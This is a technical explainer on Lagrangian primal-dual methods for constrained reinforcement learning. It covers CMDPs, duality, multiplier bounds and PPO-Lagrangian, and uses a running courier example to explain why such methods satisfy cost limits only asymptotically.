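# Lagrangian methods for constrained reinforcement learning and why they satisfy constraints only asymptotically

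## Constrained decision problems and what their constraints promise

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that measures harm, and seeks the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping cost under a limit. Lagrangian methods, a well-known family of algorithms for this problem, subtract a weighted cost from the reward and learn the weight together with the behaviour. Their guarantees apply to the end of training or to an average over it, so an agent may exceed the limit many times during training. How serious that is depends on what the limit applies to and when it has to hold.

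### The model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in every state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. When episodes have no fixed end, the return weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, to keep the sum finite. $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$.

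A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well, and a limit $d$. The expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ adds up costs just as $J_R(\pi)$ adds up rewards, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy with $J_C(\pi) \le d$ is feasible. A problem with several kinds of harm has several costs, each with its own limit.

A simple example is a courier with one delivery to make. The fast route has reward 1 and cost 1, where the cost might represent danger to pedestrians. The slow route has reward 0 and cost 0. A policy is the probability $p$ of taking the fast route, so the expected reward $J_R$ and expected cost $J_C$ both equal $p$. If the limit on expected cost is $d = 0.2$, the best feasible policy takes the fast route with probability 0.2.

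### Why a limit and not a penalty

A designer could drop the constraint and instead subtract a penalty for cost from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two arguments against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed trade-off takes no account of safety during training, even if it eventually leads to safe behaviour.

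The courier example shows how severe the first problem can be. With a penalty $w$ per unit of cost, the policy $p$ scores $p(1-w)$. The best policy always takes the fast route if $w < 1$, at five times the permitted cost, and never takes it if $w > 1$. At $w = 1$ every policy scores zero, so the objective does not favor $p = 0.2$ over any other policy. The problem is not limited to such small examples. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Tossing a fair coin between the two available moves in every state solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets the requirements.

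Penalties also take a lot of computation to tune. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from outside reinforcement learning, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Searching for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. They also note that raising a limit visibly changes the specification, while lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may be the better tool for soft preferences.

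The designer of a constrained problem must still define what counts as harm. If the cost function leaves out some kind of damage, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still do that damage. Critics have therefore objected that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture, plausibly, that a rule such as "do not strike a human" will carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

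Ray and colleagues' second argument deserves more caution because it relies on the agent also satisfying the constraints while exploring, and they note that the CMDP framework does not by itself describe how to achieve this. The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ defines which policies are acceptable, but it does not determine which policies an algorithm will run while searching for one.

### Solving the problem when the model is known

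If the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all known, a CMDP can be solved without trial and error. The key is to describe the policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In an episode of $H$ steps, the occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward is a weighted sum, $J_R = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)$, and expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $q$ but not in the policy, because the policy's probabilities multiply from step to step.

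Not every table of numbers $q$ describes something an agent could do. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the conditions, which amount to conservation of flow: the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of having arrived there. In the notation used here, with $\mu$ for the distribution of the first state and $P$ for the transition probabilities, the whole problem reads

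$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le d,\\
& \textstyle\sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s) \ \text{ for every } s,\\
& \textstyle\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } h \ge 2.
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Its solution $q$ gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $q_h(s,a) / \sum_b q_h(s,b)$. For the courier, the programme reduces to maximising $q(\text{fast})$ subject to $q(\text{fast}) + q(\text{slow}) = 1$ and $q(\text{fast}) \le 0.2$.

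The programme needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. It also has one variable for every combination of step, state and action. A thousand states, ten actions and a hundred steps already make a million variables, and a robot's camera image has vastly more than a thousand possible states. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name these obstacles as a main reason why CMDPs had not been popular in reinforcement learning. Lagrangian methods avoid both obstacles by turning the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can attempt from experience.

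They usually also assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to satisfy every constraint strictly, so that $J_C(\bar\pi) < d$. For the courier, always taking the slow route satisfies the condition with slack of 0.2. If the limit were zero, always taking the slow route would still solve the problem, but no policy would have slack and the condition would fail. Slack makes it possible to repair a policy that exceeds the limit. If the policy overshoots by $\varepsilon$, choosing $\bar\pi$ at the start of an episode with probability $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{slack})$, and the overshooting policy otherwise, brings the expected cost back to exactly $d$. When the slack is tiny compared with $\varepsilon$, that probability is close to 1, and the repair loses nearly all of the overshooting policy's reward advantage over $\bar\pi$. Efroni and colleagues therefore include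 in their bounds for Lagrangian algorithms the reward that $\bar\pi$ gives up relative to the optimum, divided by its slack. For the courier, this ratio is 0.2/0.2, or 1.

### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

An ordinary MDP of this finite kind always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. In the linear programme without the cost limit, the permitted occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. The cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners along the edges it crosses. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove a general version: under mild conditions, a problem with $J$ constraints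 has an optimal solution that mixes at most $J+1$ deterministic policies. The courier has one constraint and mixes "always fast" with weight 0.2 and "always slow" with weight 0.8. A related theorem in *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), which builds on earlier results by Eitan Altman, also relates the amount of randomising an optimal policy needs to the number of constraints.

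The same limit rules out the usual way of solving MDPs, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state separately. Because all states share one cost limit, the right action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in the others.

This kind of randomness is sometimes undesirable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But if the policy had to be deterministic, the courier would have to go slowly every time and lose all the reward. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is also NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient exact method is known, whereas the randomised optimum can be found by solving the linear programme. McMahan presents an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic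 policies in polynomial time.

### What the limit applies to

An expected total is an average over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed a limit that the average meets. Suppose the courier now makes ten deliveries a day and the operator sets a limit of 2 on the day's total cost $C$. Taking the fast route with probability 0.2 each time gives an expected cost of exactly 2, so the policy is feasible, but the total is 3 or more on about 32 per cent of days. Whether those days break the rule depends on whether the operator meant to limit the average or each day's total.

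| What the limit applies to | Condition | A best plan for ten deliveries | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 2$ | fast with probability 0.2 each time | 2 |
| Probability of exceeding a total | $\Pr(C > 2) \le 0.1$ | two fast deliveries on 90% of days, ten on the rest | 2.8 |
| Each trajectory | $C \le 2$ every day | exactly two fast deliveries | 2 |
| Each step | cost of each delivery at most 0.2 | always slow | 0 |

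The second line shows that the constraints in the table do not become steadily stricter from top to bottom. A limit on the probability of excess ignores the size of the excess, so the best plan under it is reckless one day in ten and breaks the expected-total limit. Some constraints do imply others. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and uses the standard result that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of visits to such states. A limit of 0.01 on expected visits therefore also caps the chance of any visit at 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, similarly explains that a suitable choice of cost can ensure that a robot stays in a safe region for a whole episode with a chosen probability,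 although the cost-based and probability-based formulations are not equivalent.

To obey a limit on each trajectory, the agent must keep track of how much of the limit it has already used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. Under a hard cap of 5 on damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its expected return is the same, but about a sixth of episodes end with no damage and about a third end with more than 5.

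A limit on each step is stricter still. When it applies to the cost itself rather than an average, every action the agent might take has to be acceptable, so mixing safe and unsafe actions no longer helps. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) argues similarly, for a worst-case setting, that an agent mixing the two still violates the constraint whenever it plays the unsafe action. Wachi and colleagues observe that such formulations usually give more safety and less reward.

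### When the limit has to hold

Training produces a sequence of policies, called iterates. The weakest guarantee covers only the limit of this sequence. If the courier's probability of going fast at training step $k$ is $0.2 + 0.1/k$, the sequence meets the constraint in the limit but breaks it at every step, including the last. A guarantee on the average over training allows the courier to alternate between probabilities of 0 and 0.4, so that half of all iterates have twice the permitted cost. A guarantee for the last iterate covers the policy that the operator will deploy, which may be enough if all the training took place in a simulator. An agent that learns on real streets or with real patients needs training-time safety, which requires a guarantee for every iterate.

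When during training a limit holds is a separate question from whether it applies to expected cost or to the cost of each trajectory. An algorithm might keep expected cost under the limit at every iterate, or keep each trajectory's cost under it only once training has converged.

The ordinary Lagrangian method makes two undemanding choices: it constrains the expected total, and it does so in the limit or on average over training. Chow and colleagues describe the resulting policy as safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about its behaviour at each training iteration, and Castellano and colleagues write that the number of violations during training may be unbounded. Even these limited guarantees are uncertain for the versions that practitioners run with neural networks. Wachi and colleagues record whether the safety guarantee of each algorithm in their survey holds during training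 or after convergence. They list neither for PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add a learned Lagrange multiplier to two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms.

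## How a multiplier turns the constraint into a price

A Lagrange multiplier is a price on each unit of cost. Lagrangian methods use it to replace the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, in which the agent may exceed the limit but is penalized for doing so. At the right price, the best score in the unconstrained problem equals the reward of the best feasible policy, but a policy that achieves this score may still break the constraint.

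### The Lagrangian

With one constraint and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ from a policy's objective for each unit above the limit and adds $\lambda$ for each unit below it. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the adjustments are summed.

The Lagrangian enforces the constraint if an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda \ge 0$ to make the Lagrangian as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push the Lagrangian towards minus infinity by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R(\pi)$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

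Lagrangian methods reverse the order, fixing $\lambda$ and then looking for the best policy. Reward and cost are both expected sums over the same trajectory, so they combine into one sum:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda d.$$

The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed $\lambda$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, which any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on from experience. A designer who subtracts a hand-picked penalty for cost creates exactly the same problem, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Lagrangian methods add a criterion for choosing $\lambda$.

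### The dual function

The criterion comes from the dual function, the best value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves at a given price:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, $g(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the reward of the best feasible policy. That policy satisfies the constraint and incurs no penalty, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, and $g(\lambda)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that gives the lowest bound.

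This problem is much better behaved than the original one. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, with value $J_R(\pi)$ at $\lambda = 0$ and slope $d - J_C(\pi)$. The dual function is the maximum of these lines at each $\lambda$, so it is always convex, however complicated the policies are. The dual also has only one variable per constraint, even when the policy is a neural network with millions of parameters.

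If $\pi_\lambda$ is the only best policy at price $\lambda$, its line is the highest there, so the slope of the dual function is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, which is easy to measure. When the policy's cost is over the limit, the slope is negative, so raising the price lowers the bound. When the cost is under the limit, the slope is positive, so lowering the price lowers the bound. Because the dual function is convex, its slope never decreases as the price rises, so the cost of the best policy never increases. Where several policies tie for best, the function may have a corner and no single slope.

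The courier from the previous section takes the fast route with probability $p$, which is both the expected reward and the expected cost, under a limit of 0.2. The Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda) = p - \lambda(p - 0.2) = p(1-\lambda) + 0.2\lambda.$$

When $\lambda < 1$, the best choice is $p = 1$, which gives $g(\lambda) = 1 - 0.8\lambda$. When $\lambda > 1$, the best choice is $p = 0$, which gives $g(\lambda) = 0.2\lambda$. The dual function reaches its minimum of 0.2 where the two lines meet, at $\lambda^* = 1$.

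| Price $\lambda$ | Best policy | Expected cost | Dual function | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | always fast | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 1 | every policy ties | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | corner |
| 1.5 | always slow | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | always slow | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

### Why there is no gap

The courier's lowest bound, 0.2, equals the reward of the best feasible policy. In other optimisation problems the lowest bound can be higher than the best feasible value, and the difference is called the duality gap. The courier's problem also has a gap if the courier may not randomise. Always going slowly is then the only feasible policy, and its reward is 0. The dual function stays the same, because for every multiplier one of the two deterministic policies is optimal, so the lowest bound is still 0.2 and the gap is 0.2.

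The duality gap comes from the shape of the trade-off between cost and reward. Let $F(x)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most $x$. For the courier who can randomise, $F(x) = x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. For the courier who cannot, $F$ is 0 for $x$ below 1 and jumps to 1 at $x = 1$. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, take the lowest straight line of slope $\lambda$ that lies on or above the graph of $F$. The dual function $g(\lambda)$ is the height of that line at $x = d$. If $F$ is concave, meaning that its graph has no dents, one of these lines touches the graph at $d$ and the gap is zero (if the graph is vertical at $d$, this would need an infinite multiplier). If the graph has a dent at $d$, every line passes above it there, so the gap is positive.

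We can use occupancy measures, the tables of how often a policy takes each action in each state, to show that the frontier of a CMDP is concave. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, the result satisfies the same flow conditions, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in occupancy, so this policy's reward is the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits. The frontier's value midway between the limits is therefore at least the average of its values at the two limits, as concavity requires.

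This reasoning goes back to linear programming for CMDPs. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that for problems with countably many states, a linear programme and its dual have no gap under appropriate conditions. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is also zero for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and costs and the Slater condition. Their proof uses the concavity of the frontier, and relies on an earlier result by Vivek Borkar for the convexity of the set of occupancy measures.

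The result is surprising because expected reward is not concave in the policy itself. Suppose the courier earns a reward of 1 only by taking a shortcut at each of two successive junctions, and never reaches the second junction after declining the first shortcut. If the courier takes the shortcut with probability $x$ at the first junction and $y$ at the second, the expected reward is $xy$. Never taking a shortcut earns 0 and always taking them earns 1. Averaging these two policies' probabilities gives $x = y = 1/2$ and a reward of only 1/4, below the average of 1/2. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that reaches the second junction half the time and always takes the shortcut there, so $x = 1/2$, $y = 1$, and the expected reward is 1/2.

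A zero duality gap does not make it easier to find the best policy for a given multiplier. A neural network's parameters determine action probabilities rather than occupancy measures, so training may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm comes within some $\delta$ of the Lagrangian's maximum, and $\delta$ appears in their error bound for the dual value.

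The argument also depends on one occupancy measure determining both reward and cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where this fails. The designer knows only a range for a transition probability, and judges reward and cost each by its own worst case within that range. The duality gap is then positive, but it is zero when the range is a single value.

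### What a limited policy class costs

The zero-gap theorem covers policies that can assign any probabilities to actions in every state, but a particular neural network can represent only some of these. Paternain and colleagues require that, for every possible policy, the network can represent one close to it, meaning that the absolute differences between their action probabilities sum to at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. These differences accumulate over time, but discounting keeps the total difference between the two policies' normalised occupancy measures below $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

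Multiplying returns, costs and the limit by $1-\gamma$ turns totals into averages per step. On that scale, the lowest bound $D_\theta$ that the restricted class gives satisfies

$$F(d) \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; F(d) - \bigl(B_r + \lambda_\varepsilon B_c\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for the problem with its limit tightened by $B_c\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The term with $B_r$ is the reward lost because the network only approximates the best policy. The term with $B_c$ is the reward given up by tightening the limit enough that the approximation still meets the original one.

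Paternain and colleagues conclude that using a parametrised policy loses almost nothing. That is true when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, but the constant multiplying $\varepsilon$ can be large. With rewards and costs of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a multiplier of 1, the bound on the loss is $200\varepsilon$. A network with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ could therefore lose 0.2 when the highest possible return is 1. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller.

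Many networks also fall short of the assumption because, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, they usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A bell-shaped distribution over steering angles cannot put 20 per cent of its probability on a sharp left, 80 per cent on a sharp right and nothing in between. In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. When the agent's policy had to treat larger blocks of neighbouring positions alike, the duality gap grew, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

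A restricted policy class can still have no gap. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) states that it is sufficient for the Slater condition to hold and for the occupancy measures the class can reach to form a convex set. The courier who cannot randomise can reach only two occupancy measures and none of the mixtures between them, so the condition fails. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) extends the approximation bound of Paternain and colleagues to risk-averse problems, under an added assumption that makes the gap zero for unrestricted policies.

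### How high the price can be

The Slater condition also limits how large $\lambda^*$ can be. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose cost is below the limit by some slack. The dual function at $\lambda^*$ is at least the Lagrangian of $\bar\pi$, and with no gap it equals $F(d)$, so

$$F(d) = g(\lambda^*) \ge J_R(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* \cdot \text{slack}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{F(d) - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\text{slack}}.$$

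Ding, Zhang and colleagues give this proof in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2022). The right-hand side is the ratio that Efroni and colleagues include in their bounds. For the courier, it equals $\lambda^*$.

A designer rarely knows $F(d)$ in advance, but a cruder bound on $\lambda^*$ needs less information. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) considers episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $H$ and $\lambda^*$ is at most $H$ divided by the slack. Its algorithm caps the multiplier at a value at least this large. For 100 steps and a slack of 0.5, the cap would be at least 200, which may be far above $\lambda^*$. A cap below $\lambda^*$ would be worse. If the courier's multiplier could not rise above 0.9, the best policy would be to take the fast route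 every time.

When no policy satisfies the constraint with slack, the optimal multipliers may have no upper bound. With a limit of zero, the courier's dual function is $1 - \lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 1 and zero for larger $\lambda$. The duality gap is still zero, but every multiplier of 1 or more is optimal.

### The right price may not identify the right policy

Every policy has the same Lagrangian value at $\lambda^* = 1$, so the optimal multiplier does not lead the courier to $p = 0.2$. A nearly optimal multiplier doesn't either. The dual function is 0.21, just 0.01 above its minimum, at both $\lambda = 0.9875$ and $\lambda = 1.05$, but the best policy is always to go fast at the first value and always to go slowly at the second.

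A guarantee about the dual value therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues gives this kind of guarantee, since it bounds the difference between $g(\lambda)$ after a number of updates and the best feasible reward. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes this as a problem for methods that optimise the dual, because they bound an error in the dual, whereas the goal is a policy with high reward and little constraint violation.

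With the multiplier fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses this fact to show why plugging in the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ does not solve a CMDP. If the best feasible policy has to randomise, every deterministic policy is either infeasible or worse, yet at $\lambda^*$ at least one of them ties with the best feasible policy.

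The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only playing all three equally often leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing strategy. Likewise, the courier's Lagrangian at $p = 0.2$ is 0.2 at every price, so an opponent who chooses the price cannot lower it. The opponent can lower it by raising the price if $p = 1$, or by dropping the price to zero if $p = 0$.

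With several constraints, the tie can be even less informative. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues analyze how the multipliers affect their agent, which must divide its time between two regions and a base. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. If one multiplier exceeds both 1 and the other multiplier, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. None of these policies meets the requirements. When both multipliers equal 1, every policy ties, and finding a good one among them is as hard as the original problem.

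If the tied policies at $\lambda^*$ include one below the limit and one above it, mixing them in the right proportion gives a solution, but the designer has to keep both policies and know their costs accurately. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead feed the multiplier to the policy as part of its state and keep updating the multiplier after training.

Changing the objective can remove the tie. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The best policy at each price is then unique, and the dual function has no corners. If the weight on the bonus is $\tau$, the courier's best policy at price $\lambda$ is

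$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the best multiplier is about 1.139, which gives the required $p = 0.2$. But the policy is still sensitive to the multiplier. At 1.1, about 3 per cent too low, the courier goes fast with probability 0.27 and exceeds the limit by about a third. A larger $\tau$ makes the policy less sensitive, but in most problems it also moves the solution further from the policy that earns the most reward.

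*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a quadratic penalty instead. At $\lambda = 1$ and for $p$ near 0.2, the courier's objective becomes $0.2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(p-0.2)^2$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and its only maximum is at $p = 0.2$. Because the penalty depends on the policy's expected total cost, the reward for each action changes with the policy, so the agent no longer faces an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. A very large $\beta$ also makes the optimisation numerically difficult.

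### What this means for hand-tuned penalties

Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained and weighted problems as essentially equivalent because both trace out the same frontier. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in Calvo-Fullana et al. that the two are not equivalent. Both statements are defensible. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of reward and cost, so for each limit there is a multiplier at which the best feasible policy maximises that sum. But other policies may maximise it too, and training with that multiplier may produce one of them instead.

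A multiplier can also fail to specify the limit. In the courier example, the correct multiplier is 1 for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the frontier is straight there. A designer who wants an expected cost of 0.2 and one who would accept 0.7 would therefore choose the same reward $r - \lambda c$, which does not include the limit.

A designer could avoid this by penalising only the excess over the limit, for example by maximising $p - C\max(p - 0.2,\, 0)$. For any $C$ greater than 1 the best choice is $p = 0.2$, so the designer needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$, which the Slater condition provides. Ding and colleagues use such an expression in their analysis, with $C$ at least twice $\lambda^*$, to turn a bound on reward and excess together into a bound on the excess alone. As a training objective, it has the same drawback as the quadratic penalty, because the excess depends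 on the policy's expected total and no fixed reward for individual steps can express it.

Even when a single fixed multiplier would suffice, it is hard to find in advance. Where the frontier is smooth, the right multiplier $\lambda^*$ is its slope at the cost limit, which is the rate at which reward rises as the permitted cost increases. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, interpret a steep slope as a sign that the constraint is very restrictive. The slope depends on transition probabilities that the designer does not know. It also depends on the units, so doubling every reward doubles $\lambda^*$. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement-learning problem itself, because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the final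 policy's cost.

With one constraint, a designer could search for a multiplier by trial and error, raising it after each training run that ends above the limit and lowering it after each that ends below. With three constraints, trying ten values of each multiplier takes a thousand runs. The search can also end at a multiplier that doesn't produce a safe policy. Spoor and colleagues picked fixed multipliers from a sweep of 25 values, and the resulting agents still exceeded the limit on some tasks.

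A learning algorithm can instead adjust the multiplier within a single training run. The slope of the dual function is the limit minus the cost of the best policy at the current multiplier. An algorithm that measures its policy's cost as it trains can estimate this slope and so tell which way to move the multiplier. The estimate can be inaccurate, because the policy may still be far from the best one at that multiplier.

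## The training loop that learns the policy and the multiplier together

A Lagrangian algorithm learns the policy and the multiplier in a single training run by alternating between updates to each. It measures the current policy's cost, adjusts the multiplier a little, improves the policy a little using the new multiplier, and repeats. In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable, hence the name primal-dual method.

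### One iteration

An iteration begins with a batch of episodes in which the agent follows its current policy. The average total cost per episode, $\hat J_C$, is an estimate of $J_C(\pi)$. The algorithm then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The update is a small step down the dual function if the policy is the best one at the current multiplier. Taking the maximum with zero rules out a negative price, which would pay the agent for causing harm. Finally, the algorithm uses the same batch to improve the policy on the priced reward $r - \lambda c$.

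Suppose the courier takes the fast route half the time, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Over a large batch, the average cost is about 0.5, which is 0.3 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.15. A fast delivery is now worth 0.85 and a slow one is still worth 0, so the policy update makes the fast route more likely even though the courier already takes it too often. The updates lower that probability only once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

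Ignoring the floor at zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of cost minus limit over all past updates. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control and propose adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change.

### PPO-Lagrangian

Most benchmarks include a version built on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch but limits how far the action probabilities can move before the agent collects new data, because data from the old policy becomes unreliable for updating the new one once the two differ too much.

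PPO judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. To estimate advantages, it trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each state. PPO-Lagrangian has one critic for reward and another for cost:

```
initialise policy π, reward critic V_R, cost critic V_C, multiplier λ ≥ 0
repeat:
    run π for a batch of episodes, recording states, actions, rewards, costs
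    J ← average total cost per episode in the batch
    λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J − d))
    for each recorded step:
        A_R ← reward advantage, estimated with V_R
        A_C ← cost advantage, estimated with V_C
        A   ← (A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ)
    update π by several rounds of PPO on the advantages A
    update V_R and V_C to fit the recorded rewards and costs
```

In the PPO step, let $\rho$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

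$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where "clip" cuts off values outside the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, which Spoor and colleagues use, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain.

The order of the updates varies. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, updates the multiplier before the policy. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) updates the policy first and then uses the new policy's cost to update the multiplier. In both cases, the multiplier changes in response to a cost only after the agent has incurred it.

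### What each setting can break

A simpler design trains a single critic on $r - \lambda c$. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses this design in its algorithm, RCPO. However, the critic's predictions go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Suppose that from some state the policy will collect a further reward of 10 and incur a cost of 5. The penalized value is 5 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0 at $\lambda = 2$, so a critic that has learned the first value must be retrained to predict the second. Two critics learn the 10 and the 5 separately, so the algorithm can combine them for any $\lambda$. Stooke and colleagues use two critics because the multiplier may change rapidly.

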